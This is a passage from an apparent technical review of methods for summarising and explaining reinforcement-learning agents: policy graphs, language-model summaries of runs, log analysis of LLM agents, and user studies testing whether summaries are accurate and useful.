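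The user writes short statements, such as "moving right slowly", each with a test for whether it is true of a state. CAPS labels each group with the statements that are true of more than a set share of its states, joined with "and" or "or". The labels can be vague. One for CartPole allows the cart to be moving left or right, and to be on the left or in the middle.

McCalmon and colleagues recruited 120 online workers to test the graphs on Mountain Car. Each worker saw a frame from an episode and picked the matching node. The researchers then revealed the correct node and asked what the agent would do next, with three actions to choose from. These are the results over all responses:

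| Graph shown | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's headline comparison of 80% with 10% uses only the 20 slowest responses per graph. The gap is also large across all responses, but much of it probably arises because the graphs from Topin and Veloso's method had no descriptions, so workers had little chance of finding the right node. People without a graph did much worse than guessing, presumably because they expected the car to drive straight towards the flag instead of rocking back and forth first.

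McCalmon and colleagues also compared the actions each graph predicted with the agent's actual actions over about 2,000 simulated steps per task. CAPS matched or beat the other two methods in four of five tasks. In the fifth, a grid world, Topin and Veloso's method did better because it could effectively memorise the action for each state.

In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) add the expected number of remaining steps and the probability of failure to each node. For example, when the car is high on the left slope and moving left slowly, the graph shows that it stops accelerating, has about 47 steps to go and has a 0% chance of failing. Readers can therefore see how well the agent is doing as well as what it will do.

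### ASAP: groups with the same focus of attention

Writing statements and tests becomes laborious in complex tasks. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, instead describe each group by the features that affect the agent's choice. An attention map gives every feature a weight g between 0 and 1, which determines how much of its real value to keep:

ŝ = g × s + (1 − g) × s₀

Here s is the real state, s₀ is the starting state and ŝ is the masked state. A feature with weight 1 keeps its real value, and one with weight 0 takes its starting value. A neural network learns the maps and the groups together. Its training favours keeping the policy's action probabilities nearly the same for ŝ as for s, making the weights as small as possible, and using one map per group.

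In Flappy Bird, where a bird has to flap through gaps between pipes, this produced 11 groups. The bird does most of its flapping in two of them. In one of those two, the map gives weight to the next pipe's position, especially its lower edge, and to the bird's rotation, but not to its speed.

A weight of zero means that the policy would act much the same if the feature had its starting value, so it doesn't show that the agent ignores the feature. In Mountain Car, one group has zero weight on both position and speed because the agent behaves in those states as it does at the start.

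Bekkemoen and Langseth tested the groups by replacing the policy with a single fixed action per group and letting the result play. The table shows average returns over 100 episodes:

| What chooses the actions | Mountain Car | CartPole | Acrobot | Flappy Bird | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −114 | 500 | −73 | 480 | 306 |
| ASAP groups | −133 | 500 | −96 | 458 | 338 |
| Groups based on activations | −114 | 201 | −89 | 2 | 310 |
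| Groups based on the raw state | −200 | 44 | −500 | 2 | 51 |

With 5 to 11 groups, ASAP kept most of the policy's performance in every task. Grouping by raw state failed badly, which confirms that similar-looking states often need different actions. Bekkemoen and Langseth chose the number of groups by hand after inspecting several runs, which may have favoured their method. They did not test the graphs on people and leave image inputs to future work.

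### Few groups or accurate ones

A graph with few groups is easy to read but merges situations that the agent treats differently. In the extreme case, the whole ghost game becomes a single group labelled "steps forward". If taking either lane at the fork counts as a step forward, this label correctly describes 90% of the careful agent's turns. But a player that followed it would play as the careless agent does, and score far worse.

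With too many groups, the graph becomes unreadable and each arrow's probability is estimated from few transitions. If 500 steps are spread evenly over 20 groups, each group has 25 outgoing transitions. An arrow with a true probability of 5% then has a 28% chance of not appearing.

The way to find a balance is to test graphs of several sizes on runs that played no part in building them:

1. Set aside about a third of the ordinary episodes. Keep each episode whole, because neighbouring steps are so alike that splitting them between the two sets would make the test too easy.
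2. Build graphs with, say, 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups from the remaining episodes.
3. Measure how often the agent takes the group's usual action in the held-out episodes. Compare this with the score for a single group, and look at each group separately so that common situations don't hide errors in rare ones.
4. For each held-out step, compare where the agent was 1, 5 and 20 steps later with the probabilities that the graph gives.
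5. Choose the smallest graph after which these scores hardly improve.

Step 4 matters because the action labels can all be correct even when the arrows are wrong, as in the first ghost graph. If a simulator is available, replaying the task with one action per group also shows whether the remaining errors significantly reduce the reward.

Giving each group a simple rule instead of a single action also keeps the number of groups down. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) divides the state space into regions and fits a linear formula to the agent's actions in each. The algorithm adds a region where the formula's error is too large and merges neighbouring regions with similar formulas. On two simple control tasks, the resulting policies matched or slightly outperformed the original. The reader has fewer regions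 to learn but has to understand a formula for each.

### Missing arrows and impossible paths

*StructRL* (2026), which uses graphs of past transitions to train agents, distinguishes two faults that also affect policy graphs. If states with different successors share a node, the graph can join the beginning of one run to the end of another, producing a path the agent never takes. The graph also omits any transition that never occurred in the recording, even if it is possible.

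Tidying up a graph can remove real transitions too. Zahavy and colleagues cut arrows with a probability below 10%, and Bekkemoen and Langseth left those below 2% out of their Flappy Bird graph. If a robot falls on 1% of its moves out of a group, either rule would delete the arrow that shows the fall. Arrows that lead to failure should stay in the graph, however low their probability.

Before reporting a path through several nodes, an analyst should count how many recorded episodes contain it. A count such as 31 of 200 episodes is an observation of what the agent did, whereas a probability obtained by multiplying the probabilities on the arrows depends on the Markov assumption. If no episode contains the path, the analyst can start the agent from recorded states in the path's first group and check whether it ever follows the rest.

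### Several agents acting together

Separate graphs can mislead when agents work as a team. Suppose two rescue robots each begin with one of three jobs: putting out a fire, helping a victim or fetching supplies. They never choose the same job. In 100 runs, their first jobs are:

| Robot A | Robot B | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Victim | 20 |
| Fire | Supplies | 20 |
| Victim | Fire | 20 |
| Supplies | Fire | 20 |
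| Victim | Supplies | 10 |
| Supplies | Victim | 10 |

Each robot starts with the fire in 40 runs and with each of the other jobs in 30, but the two robots never go to the fire together. A separate graph for each robot would highlight the fire, so a reader would wrongly conclude that they usually go there together.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, address this problem for teams in which each agent has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. They summarise an episode as a Hasse diagram, which shows which tasks must come before others:

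1. List the tasks each agent completed, in order.
2. Draw one node per task and write on it the names of all the agents that took part.
3. Draw an arrow from each task to the next one on the same agent's list.
4. Remove any arrow whose order already follows from a longer path.

If robot A clears rubble and robot B fetches a stretcher before they carry a victim together, the diagram has arrows from both earlier tasks to the carrying task. No path connects the two earlier tasks, so the diagram doesn't specify which happens first.

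For nine agents with seven tasks, the diagrams averaged 8 nodes and about 8 arrows. Separate graphs for the same agents had 534 nodes and 525 arrows in total. This comparison overstates how much smaller the diagrams are, because each diagram covers one episode and the separate graphs cover 100. All 100 episodes in this setting produced different diagrams, so the most frequent diagram would represent only one episode.

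Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries on 20 people, who answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to, and which tasks had to come first. Everyone used both the new summaries and a set of separate graphs that highlighted each robot's most likely sequence. The new summaries showed the three most frequent plans as tables of assignments and lists of ordering rules, with the likelihood of each plan. On average, people answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the graphs.

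Participants also rated the new summaries as significantly more complete (p ≈ 0.04), but their ratings for understanding, satisfaction, detail, actionability, reliability and trustworthiness did not differ significantly. With seven ratings compared, one difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The improvement in correct answers is much stronger evidence (p ≤ 0.01), although it comes from a small group recruited through university mailing lists.

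## Summarising runs in words with a language model

A language model can write an account of what an agent does, which readers of a policy graph have to work out from its nodes and arrows. The analyst turns each recorded observation and action into a short sentence, collects many episodes, and asks the model to describe recurring patterns. The summary can draw on more episodes than a person would watch, but its false statements are hard to spot because the writing is fluent.

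### From game states to a page of text

Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, introduce a method called SySLLM, which works as follows:

1. Write two captioners, which are functions that put an observation or an action into words. One observation might become "locked red door two squares ahead, key on the left", and an action might become "turn left".
2. Run the agent and store each step in a text buffer, with the captioned observation, the captioned action, the reward so far and the episode number.
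3. Combine the buffer with a prompt that describes the task and lists what to look for, such as recurring habits, inconsistencies between episodes and how far the agent can see.
4. If the buffer is too long for the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), split it into pieces that fit. Summarise each piece, then summarise the summaries, and repeat if these are still too long.
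5. Generate K candidate summaries. Convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings, and average the K embeddings. Rank the candidates by their distance from this average and keep the one ranked K/2.

An earlier version of the work, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), used ten candidates and kept the fifth closest to their average. Summaries near the average tended to be broad, while those further away described particular situations in detail, so the middle one is a compromise. This step doesn't compare the candidates with the runs, so if most of the ten contain the same mistake, the chosen one probably does too.

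Splitting the buffer can also obscure how often things happen. If one of five partial summaries mentions that the agent sometimes gets stuck, the final summary can't show whether this happened in one episode or ten. Asking for episode numbers in every partial summary would help.

### What the summaries contained

Admoni and colleagues tried SySLLM on nine agents. Seven played in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. Of the three that had to find a key and unlock a door, one had a wide view, one saw only a 3 × 3 area, and one acted at random. The other four each had a different task, such as getting past lava or opening two doors in the right order. The last two played Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. One had learned to collect resources and the other acted at random.

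The language model, gpt-4-turbo, received 50 episodes of each MiniGrid agent but only five of each Crafter agent. A habit that appears in one in ten Crafter episodes has a 59% chance of not appearing in any of the five.

The summaries made specific claims. According to one, the short-sighted agent walks forward until it meets an obstacle and keeps to the wall on its right. According to another, the Crafter collector reliably makes basic tools but struggles with more advanced achievements.

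The 2025 version prints one summary in full, for the unlocking agent with the wide view, and some of its claims can be compared with the agent's results in 500 test episodes. The summary gives a range of 15 to 25 steps for successful episodes, which is about right, since the test results work out at an average of 16 or 17. But it also refers to 70 episodes when the buffer held 50, possibly because the prompt mentions a limit of 70 steps per episode. It reports no evidence of the agent getting stuck, although the agent failed to open the door in 7% of the test episodes. If the logged episodes had a similar failure rate, there was only a 3% chance that all 50 succeeded.

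### Agreement with experts

Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning took part in the main test of SySLLM's accuracy. For each agent, three of these experts watched a 120-second video and wrote their own summaries, following the guidelines in the model's prompt. The researchers then split every summary into single claims. Recall is the share of an expert's claims that also appear in the SySLLM summary. Precision is the share of SySLLM's claims that the experts support, including claims they hadn't made but accepted when asked. Partial matches count as half.

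| Agent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock, wide view | 0.687 | 0.864 |
| Unlock, short-sighted | 0.878 | 0.839 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Lava Gap | 0.794 | 0.811 |
| Red-Blue Doors | 0.871 | 0.834 |
| Crossing | 0.914 | 0.795 |
| Crafter, resource collector | 0.931 | 0.871 |
| Crafter, random | 0.902 | 0.929 |
| Average | 0.840 | 0.839 |

The paper gives no scores for the random unlocking agent. Three of the figures differ by about 0.02 from the average of the individual experts' scores, which hardly affects the overall result.

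A precision of 0.84 means that about one claim in six lacked support, though Admoni and colleagues take the precision scores to mean that the model invented very little. One unsupported claim was that the Crossing agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", which every expert rejected. MiniGrid has no action for checking, so no recording could have shown this.

The experts also couldn't reliably judge the model's claims, because they had seen only two minutes of video and the claims drew on 50 episodes. An expert may accept a false claim because it sounds plausible, or reject a true one about something the video didn't show. Using the same guidelines probably also raised recall, because it led the experts and the model to comment on the same topics.

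The paper also offers performance figures as further support for some claims. It pairs the claim that the wide-view agent turns towards the nearest key or door with the agent's 93% success rate, but an agent could succeed that often in many other ways. Another entry says that the Lava Gap agent jumps the gap, and gives a success rate of 100%. MiniGrid agents can't jump. The phrase may only be loose wording for walking through the gap, but the success rate would be the same whether the description was loosely worded or wrong.

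### Why people preferred the text

Admoni and colleagues then compared the text with video clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in a study of 192 online participants. Each participant watched an unlocking agent play for two minutes and rated both kinds of summary. The text scored higher on all eight scales, and 75.5% of participants preferred it.

In a second task, each participant saw only one kind of summary and had to pick out the agent it described from three 20-second videos. They did this once for each of the three unlocking agents. Both groups did better than guessing, but they did not differ significantly for any agent (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39).

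People found the text clearer and more complete, but there is no evidence that it helped them recognise an agent. This may be partly because the text offered explanations. One participant liked that it gave a reason for the agent's odd turns. Another wrote, "I identified many strategies and code that the agent is using", giving the example of always turning right at a wall, but the agent is a neural network and contains no such code. Readers of the text were also significantly more confident when matching the short-sighted agent, but not significantly more accurate.

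The rating scales also favoured the text. On one, participants rated whether the summary added insights that weren't apparent from the video they had just watched, which more clips of the same agent can't easily do.

However, the matching task doesn't show that the two formats are equally informative. For the short-sighted agent, the odds ratio between the groups was 1.39 (rough 95% interval 0.65 to 2.9), so the study could have missed a sizeable difference. Telling a random agent from one that heads for a key also takes little detail, so agents with more similar behaviour would have made a better test.

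### What the captions leave out and what the model fills in

A language model can find only patterns in what the captions record. Suppose the captions for the ghost game give the player's square but don't mention the ghost. The agent then seems to act at random on square 7, as it did in the grouping by square. The language model may describe this as hesitation, and even a much better model couldn't work out the real rule from these captions.

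The analyst can check for gaps in the captions by searching the buffer for steps that have identical captions but different actions. If the agent always takes its highest-valued action and doesn't use memory of earlier steps, each such pair means that the captions omit something the agent responds to.

The model may also fill gaps with behaviour that is typical for the task. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated search-and-rescue task. Some agents cleared rubble and treated victims as soon as they found them, while others explored every room first. The researchers gave GPT-4 a record of states and actions, then asked it to explain moves that either kind of agent might have made. It identified the strategy in 60% of cases when the agent put rescue first but in none when the agent put exploration first,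 apparently because it defaulted to rescue as the priority.

They got better results by fitting a decision tree to the agent's behaviour and giving GPT-4 the rules that led to the move. GPT-4 then identified the strategy in 90% of cases for both kinds of agent. With these explanations, the odds that the 29 participants correctly predicted the agent's next action were about 14 times as high as with explanations based on raw records. Yet the participants didn't significantly prefer the rule-based explanations, and they couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained invented claims. Some knew that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy and still liked it as much or more.

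These explanations covered single decisions. A summary of many episodes gives the model more evidence to correct a wrong assumption, but SySLLM also works from plain records of states and actions, so its model may still rely on wrong assumptions.

SySLLM's results probably understate what current models can do, since it used gpt-4-turbo, which dates from 2023. Newer models can read far longer buffers and may make fewer errors such as misstating the number of episodes. But Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with invented explanations in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, where they used Qwen3-32B to explain the decisions of three Crafter agents with different priorities. To score an explanation, they derived five predictions from it about what the agent would do if the situation changed, then made each change and ran the agent. The explanations scored 0.99 for fluency, but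 only 14% to 18% of the predictions came true.

Kim and colleagues then had the model split each draft into claims and test the doubtful ones on the agent. For example, if a draft said the agent acted because iron was present, the model could remove the iron and see whether the action changed. This raised the share of correct predictions to 46%. Having the model reflect on its draft and rewrite it without any tests was much less effective, at 18%.

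### Checking a summary by counting

Most claims in a summary of a whole policy are about how often the agent does something, so the analyst can check them in the logs:

1. Split the summary into single claims, and separate what the agent does from why it does it.
2. For each claim, define the steps or episodes in which the agent could have behaved that way, and what would count as doing so. If this is impossible, as with checking for walls, delete the claim.
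3. Count both with ordinary code. Use the saved states instead of the captions, and ordinary episodes that the language model hasn't seen.
4. Count how often the agent does the same thing when the stated condition doesn't hold. A claim that it turns left near lava means little if it turns left just as often elsewhere.
5. Test any stated reason by changing the situation and running the agent, or leave the reason out.
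6. Replace words such as "often" with figures, and add the numbers of a few example episodes.
7. Look through the failed episodes and the largest clusters for behaviour that the summary doesn't mention.

Suppose a model has summarised the careful agent in the ghost game, and the analyst checks its claims in 200 new episodes with 2,000 turns:

| Claim | Count | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| It moves steadily towards the finish | Steps forward on 1,800 of 2,000 turns | Keep, with the figure |
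| It waits when the ghost is in the doorway | Waits on 200 of the 1,000 turns with the ghost there | Add "on square 7", which makes it 200 of 200 |
| It rarely waits more than one turn | Waits longer in 50 of the 100 episodes with any waiting | Correct it |
| It takes the upper lane because it is safer | Takes the upper lane in 200 of 200 episodes, but its Q-values for the lanes are equal | Keep the choice, delete the reason |
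| It grows cautious as it nears the doorway | Waits on 0 of 400 turns on squares 5 and 6 | Delete |

The second claim is nearly right, but the count shows that it leaves out a condition about the agent's position. The ghost is in the doorway on half of all turns, including those when the agent is at the other end of the path.

The corrected summary might read: "The agent steps forward on 90% of turns and always takes the upper lane. On square 7, it waits whenever the ghost is in the doorway. In half of the episodes where it waits, it waits for more than one turn."

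*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes a way to test a whole explanation at once by converting it into rules that can choose actions. These rules could replace the agent in one task and did slightly worse than it in another. The researchers also avoid using a language model to summarise the data, because such models are designed for text, not numbers.

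### Agents whose runs are already text

When the agent is a language model, its observations and actions are already text, so they don't need captioning, but the transcripts are hard to summarise because they are long. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reviews 90 studies of such transcripts from 2024 to 2026.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a language model that was learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often break them. One transcript runs to about 50,000 tokens (word fragments), so the 6,400 games in their two training runs come to roughly 320 million. They summarised a sample of games in stages:

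1. One model condensed each game to about 10,000 tokens.
2. The same model condensed the 36 game summaries from each batch of training into one.
3. A stronger model read 50 batch summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses about how the agent's play had changed, such as increasing hostility towards Germany.

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated these hypotheses along with others produced using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that often match recognisable concepts. They judged 90% of the summariser's hypotheses helpful, compared with 85% of those based on groups of related features and 63% of those based on single features.

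The hypotheses did much worse in a practical test. Language models saw two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and had to say which was which, with or without a hypothesis to guide them. Yan and colleagues report that 3 of the 14 hypotheses made a significant difference, though the examples they list have p-values of 0.65 or more. When 32 people tried a similar task with six of the hypotheses, one improved their accuracy and the other five reduced it.

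The test put this kind of hypothesis at a disadvantage because the excerpts were only 250 tokens long, too short to show a long-term strategy, and there were only five pairs per hypothesis. Even so, the developers' approval was a poor predictor of which hypotheses would help.

Counting gave firmer results. The agent earned a small reward for each message it sent, and late in training it began sending duplicates. It also began duplicating diary entries, which earned no reward. Yan and colleagues noticed the pattern through the autoencoder's features and by reading transcripts, then confirmed it by searching the text for matching phrases. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also recommends searching for text such as error messages, and computing basic statistics such as the number of messages.

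*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) combines statistics with a language model's judgement to find out what reinforcement learning changed in a software agent. The language model compared 30 pairs of transcripts from the same tasks and preferred the later version of the agent in 25. Statistics from about 11,000 episodes of a single training run showed that conversations kept getting longer after the reward had levelled off, which the pairs could not show.

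Transcripts also contain the agent's own account of what it is doing, and a summariser may repeat it as fact. For example, it may describe a Diplomacy player that keeps promising peace as a loyal ally, even if the player's orders send armies across the border. Claims about what an agent did should rest on its orders or commands, with its messages and written reasoning counted separately.

Transluce's *Docent Agent*, a tool for investigating large collections of transcripts, cites every run behind each claim, so a reader can open those runs and check the claim. But a list of 12 runs in which an agent broke a promise doesn't show whether the agent made 15 promises or 1,500, so the analyst still has to count them.

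## Testing whether a summary is accurate and useful

Counting events in the logs can settle single claims, but someone who relies on a whole summary needs to know whether it matches the policy, which researchers call fidelity, and whether it helps readers. Both need testing, because a clear and convincing summary may be wrong, and a complete printout of an agent's Q-values would help almost nobody despite its perfect fidelity. Fidelity is better to test first, since that requires no participants.

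### Predicting actions from the summary alone

As with policy graphs, the most direct test is to use the summary alone to predict the agent's actions in held-out episodes. Suppose three people have described the careful agent in the ghost game. All of them mention the upper lane, but they disagree about when the agent waits. These are the results for 2,000 held-out turns:

| Description | Turns predicted correctly | Average over the four kinds of state | Average return of a player who follows it |
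|---|---|---|---|
| Never waits | 90% | 75% | −8 |
| Waits whenever the ghost is in the doorway | 60% | 75% | 2 |
| Waits on square 7 when the ghost is in the doorway | 100% | 100% | 10 |

"Waits whenever the ghost is in the doorway" is wrong on 800 turns when the agent is somewhere else on the path, but a player who followed it would never walk into the ghost. It therefore has a lower share of correct predictions than "never waits" but a higher return, and the average over kinds of state doesn't distinguish the two. An analyst should report all three figures, along with the score for always guessing the most common action, which here is also 90%.

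In simulations, Lage and colleagues measured the share of unseen states predicted correctly and the difference in value between the real and the reconstructed policy, averaging both over 75 random restarts. For clips, this kind of test needs a model of how a viewer generalises, and the score depends heavily on that model. A summary written as rules can make predictions without such a model. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* proposes an "activation rate", which measures how well the rules for each action match what the agent does.

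### Fresh runs, new seeds and planted flaws

If a summary gives shares, the analyst can test them on new episodes. In the maze recording used earlier, 12 of 100 episodes had a ghost near a junction. A new set of 100 will rarely contain exactly 12, so the analyst needs to know how large a difference chance could produce. If the shares are p₁ and p₂ in sets of n₁ and n₂ episodes, and p is the share in both sets combined, a rough guide is

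z = |p₁ − p₂| / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

With 17 such episodes in the new set, z is 1.0, which is unremarkable. With 25, z is 2.4, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The formula is unreliable for kinds of episode that appear only a few times.

Admoni and colleagues compared the episode length given in one text summary with the agent's average over 500 episodes. Most clip summaries don't give shares, so they can't be checked this way.

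Repeating the procedure with new random seeds shows how much a summary depends on chance. The analyst keeps the same trained agent, records new episodes and compares the new summary with the old one. If the agent were retrained, any change in the summary could come from a change in the policy. Some differences are unavoidable, because any one recording may miss rare kinds of episode. But if the summaries differ on the most common behaviours, neither is reliable. Admoni and colleagues could have measured part of this variation by comparing their ten candidate texts for each agent.

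An analyst can also build a flaw into an agent and see whether the summary exposes it. The careless agent in the ghost game could serve as the flawed agent. The description "never waits" would fail this test because it fits the careless agent on every turn and the careful one on 90% of turns. The test needs no participants if the analyst decides in advance what counts as exposing the flaw, such as a clip in which the player walks into the ghost. The analyst also needs a sound agent for comparison, because otherwise a method that makes every agent look flawed would pass.

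Olson and colleagues tried several ways to give a Space Invaders agent a flaw that nobody could spot by watching it play. An agent that couldn't see half the screen stayed in the other half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Concealing the barriers had no effect, because the agent learned where they were. The researchers couldn't train an agent to play well with the enemies concealed. Only concealing the agent's own ship gave them an agent that scored and looked normal.

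People then judged whether the explanations exposed the flaw. A method that exposes one flaw may miss another, so it is best to plant several, including the kind that would matter most in use.

### What tasks with people can and can't show

A summary with high fidelity may still be too long, too technical or too easy to misread. Researchers have tested this with several tasks:

| Task | What success shows | What it leaves open |
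|---|---|---|
| Choose the better agent | People can detect a difference in performance | Whether they know how either agent usually behaves |
| Predict an action | People can generalise to a new state | Whether they understand the agent's longer-term aims |
| Identify the agent | The summary contains something distinctive | Whether the rest of it is accurate |
| Describe the strategy or goal | People have formed a correct overall picture | Whether they could predict a particular decision |
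| Rate satisfaction | People like the summary | Whether they have learned anything true |

Asking participants to choose the better agent resembles a real purchasing decision, but the correct choice depends on how "better" is defined. In the counterfactual study by Huber and colleagues, the Pac-Man agent that avoided ghosts most had the lowest average score, 944 points against a high of 2,036. But it survived about nine times as long as the highest-scoring agent.

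When people predict an agent's next action, their answers are easy to score. However, Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so the next one may reveal little about its strategy. Some actions are also easy to guess, so Lage and colleagues chose test states in which the agent took each action equally often.

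People in that study did much worse than the computer models the researchers had used to select the clips. On the same nine states of the HIV task, the models were right 67% and 78% of the time with their own clips, while people were right less than half the time with either set. So a high computer score on held-out states doesn't guarantee that people will do well. In Atari games, Olson and colleagues avoided action prediction because agents can succeed in ways people find unintuitive. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who had explanations sometimes predicted worse than chance.

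When people choose an agent's goal from a fixed list, one clue can be enough to identify it. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Pac-Man agents with different goals, one of which was to lose a life as fast as possible. People who saw a forecast of the agent's rewards recognised this goal about half the time but did little better than guessing on the other three. Only this agent's forecasts included negative rewards, so people could identify its goal by noticing a minus sign.

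Ratings are easy to collect and help show whether people would be willing to use a summary. But *XRL-Bench* (2024), a framework for testing explanation methods automatically, warns that relying too much on human judgement can favour persuasive explanations. Gyevnar and Towers add that ratings may depend on how the questions are worded and who answers them.

### Better clips or saliency maps

Analysts can improve a summary by choosing better states or by adding detail about the decision in each state. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) tested both, using saliency maps for the added detail. These maps put a green overlay on the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's choice.

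Huber and colleagues trained three Pac-Man agents, one with the normal rewards, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Each summary had five clips, chosen at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which picks important but varied moments. The researchers split online workers into four groups of 33 or 34, one for each selection method with and without saliency maps.

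Participants first watched a summary of each agent, selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to its strategy, and described the strategy in their own words. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose which should play on their behalf. In the object task, each right answer earned a point and each wrong one lost half a point or a point. The highest possible total for the three agents was 7.

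| Clips | Saliency maps | Object score | Chose the better agent | Satisfaction after the object task (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips significantly raised the object score, with a rank-biserial correlation (which runs from −1 to 1) of 0.34 without maps and 0.58 with them. A value of 0.34 means that a randomly chosen person who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips outscores a randomly chosen person from the other group about 67% of the time, counting a tie as half. The effect on choosing the better agent was 0.30 without maps and a non-significant 0.13 with them.

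Saliency maps did not significantly improve any measure, though two results were close to significance. People who saw random clips chose the better agent more often with maps (p = 0.062), and people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips described the strategies better with maps, scoring 2.13 compared with 1.50 without them (p = 0.088).

But adding maps to random clips halved the object score. The researchers tested only for an improvement and got a p-value of 0.965. A test for a change in either direction would give about 0.07, so the maps may have done some harm. The paper's summary of results lists 17 tests, and only the effect of 0.58 would remain significant after a strict correction for that many.

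Participants rarely used the maps, mentioning them in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention covered a wide area, when it had not learned what to look at.

Two of the researchers who had trained the agents provided the right answers for the object task. They fixed the scoring before the study so they couldn't adjust it to suit the results, but the scores still measure agreement with their view of each agent.

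### Better clips or a breakdown of expected reward

Septon and colleagues expected people to find a breakdown of the agent's expected reward easier to interpret than a saliency map. Their agents learned a separate Q-value for each type of reward c, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane, and chose the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

A bar chart of the separate values shows which rewards the agent expects from an action. There were again four groups, who saw states chosen by frequency or by HIGHLIGHTS, with or without charts. After screening, 127 people remained in the motorway study and 159 in the Pac-Man study. For each pair of reward types, participants had to judge which one the agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

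People who saw charts did significantly better than people who saw only clips, both on the motorway (p-values between 0.014 and 0.018) and in Pac-Man (p < 0.001). People did better with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with clips of frequent states only in Pac-Man (p = 0.002). Once people had charts, the method of choosing states made no significant overall difference in either task.

Septon and colleagues don't give standardised effect sizes, but they do give success rates for two agents with closely matched priorities:

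| What people saw | Motorway agent that slightly preferred speed to changing lanes | Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent states | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS states | 26% | 30% |
| Frequent states with charts | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS states with charts | 55% | 31% |

They take this as a sign that combining HIGHLIGHTS with charts helps when an agent's preferences are close. The evidence is thin, because it comes from two of the seven agents in the studies and the 95% intervals for the two chart groups on the motorway overlap (34% to 54% and 41% to 69%). In Pac-Man, even the best groups did no better than guessing.

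The advantage of the charts is more convincing, but part of it could come from the format, since people with charts saw still images while the others saw videos. The task also suited the charts unusually well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. In Pac-Man, they had worked out each agent's priorities partly from its Q-values, which the charts display. Charts might help much less if people had to predict where the agent would go next.

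### Confidence and preference are poor guides to accuracy

Towers and colleagues asked 100 people to identify the goals of their four Pac-Man agents using four kinds of explanation. With four goals to choose from, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident or very confident | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53% | 57% | 3.56 |
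| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 35% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 29% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 23% | 24% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the single sentence almost as well as the video, although it barely helped them. They gave the reward forecast the lowest rating even though it came second for accuracy. Across all four explanations, people were confident or very confident in 54% of their answers, but only 38% of those answers were right. With the video, accuracy rose from 49% for neutral answers to 60% for very confident ones. With the single sentence, very confident answers were the least accurate, at 21%.

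Each of these explanations started from a single decision, but other studies have found similar gaps. All 60 people in Olson and colleagues' study said the explanations were useful, including the half who saw recorded frames, even though the frames hadn't helped them pick out the flawed agent. In Septon and colleagues' Pac-Man study, people with charts were more accurate than people with HIGHLIGHTS videos, but average satisfaction in those groups was almost the same, between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7. Most of Admoni and colleagues' participants preferred text to clips, though the text didn't help them identify agents.

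Someone who is confidently wrong about an agent may supervise it less closely than someone who is unsure. Studies should therefore ask for a confidence rating with every answer and report the accuracy at each confidence level. A percentage is more informative than a label such as "very confident". If people who say they are 80% sure are right half the time, they are overconfident by 30 percentage points.

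### Small games and lay participants

Most of these studies use small games and participants who would never have to supervise the agent. In the saliency study, 78 of the 134 participants knew AI from the media and 14 did research related to it. In the pilots, people familiar with reinforcement learning or deep learning found the maps easier to interpret, so the maps' poor results may not apply to engineers. Septon and colleagues found that HIGHLIGHTS helped in one simple task but not in another, so it is risky to assume that a result from Pac-Man will hold in a hospital.

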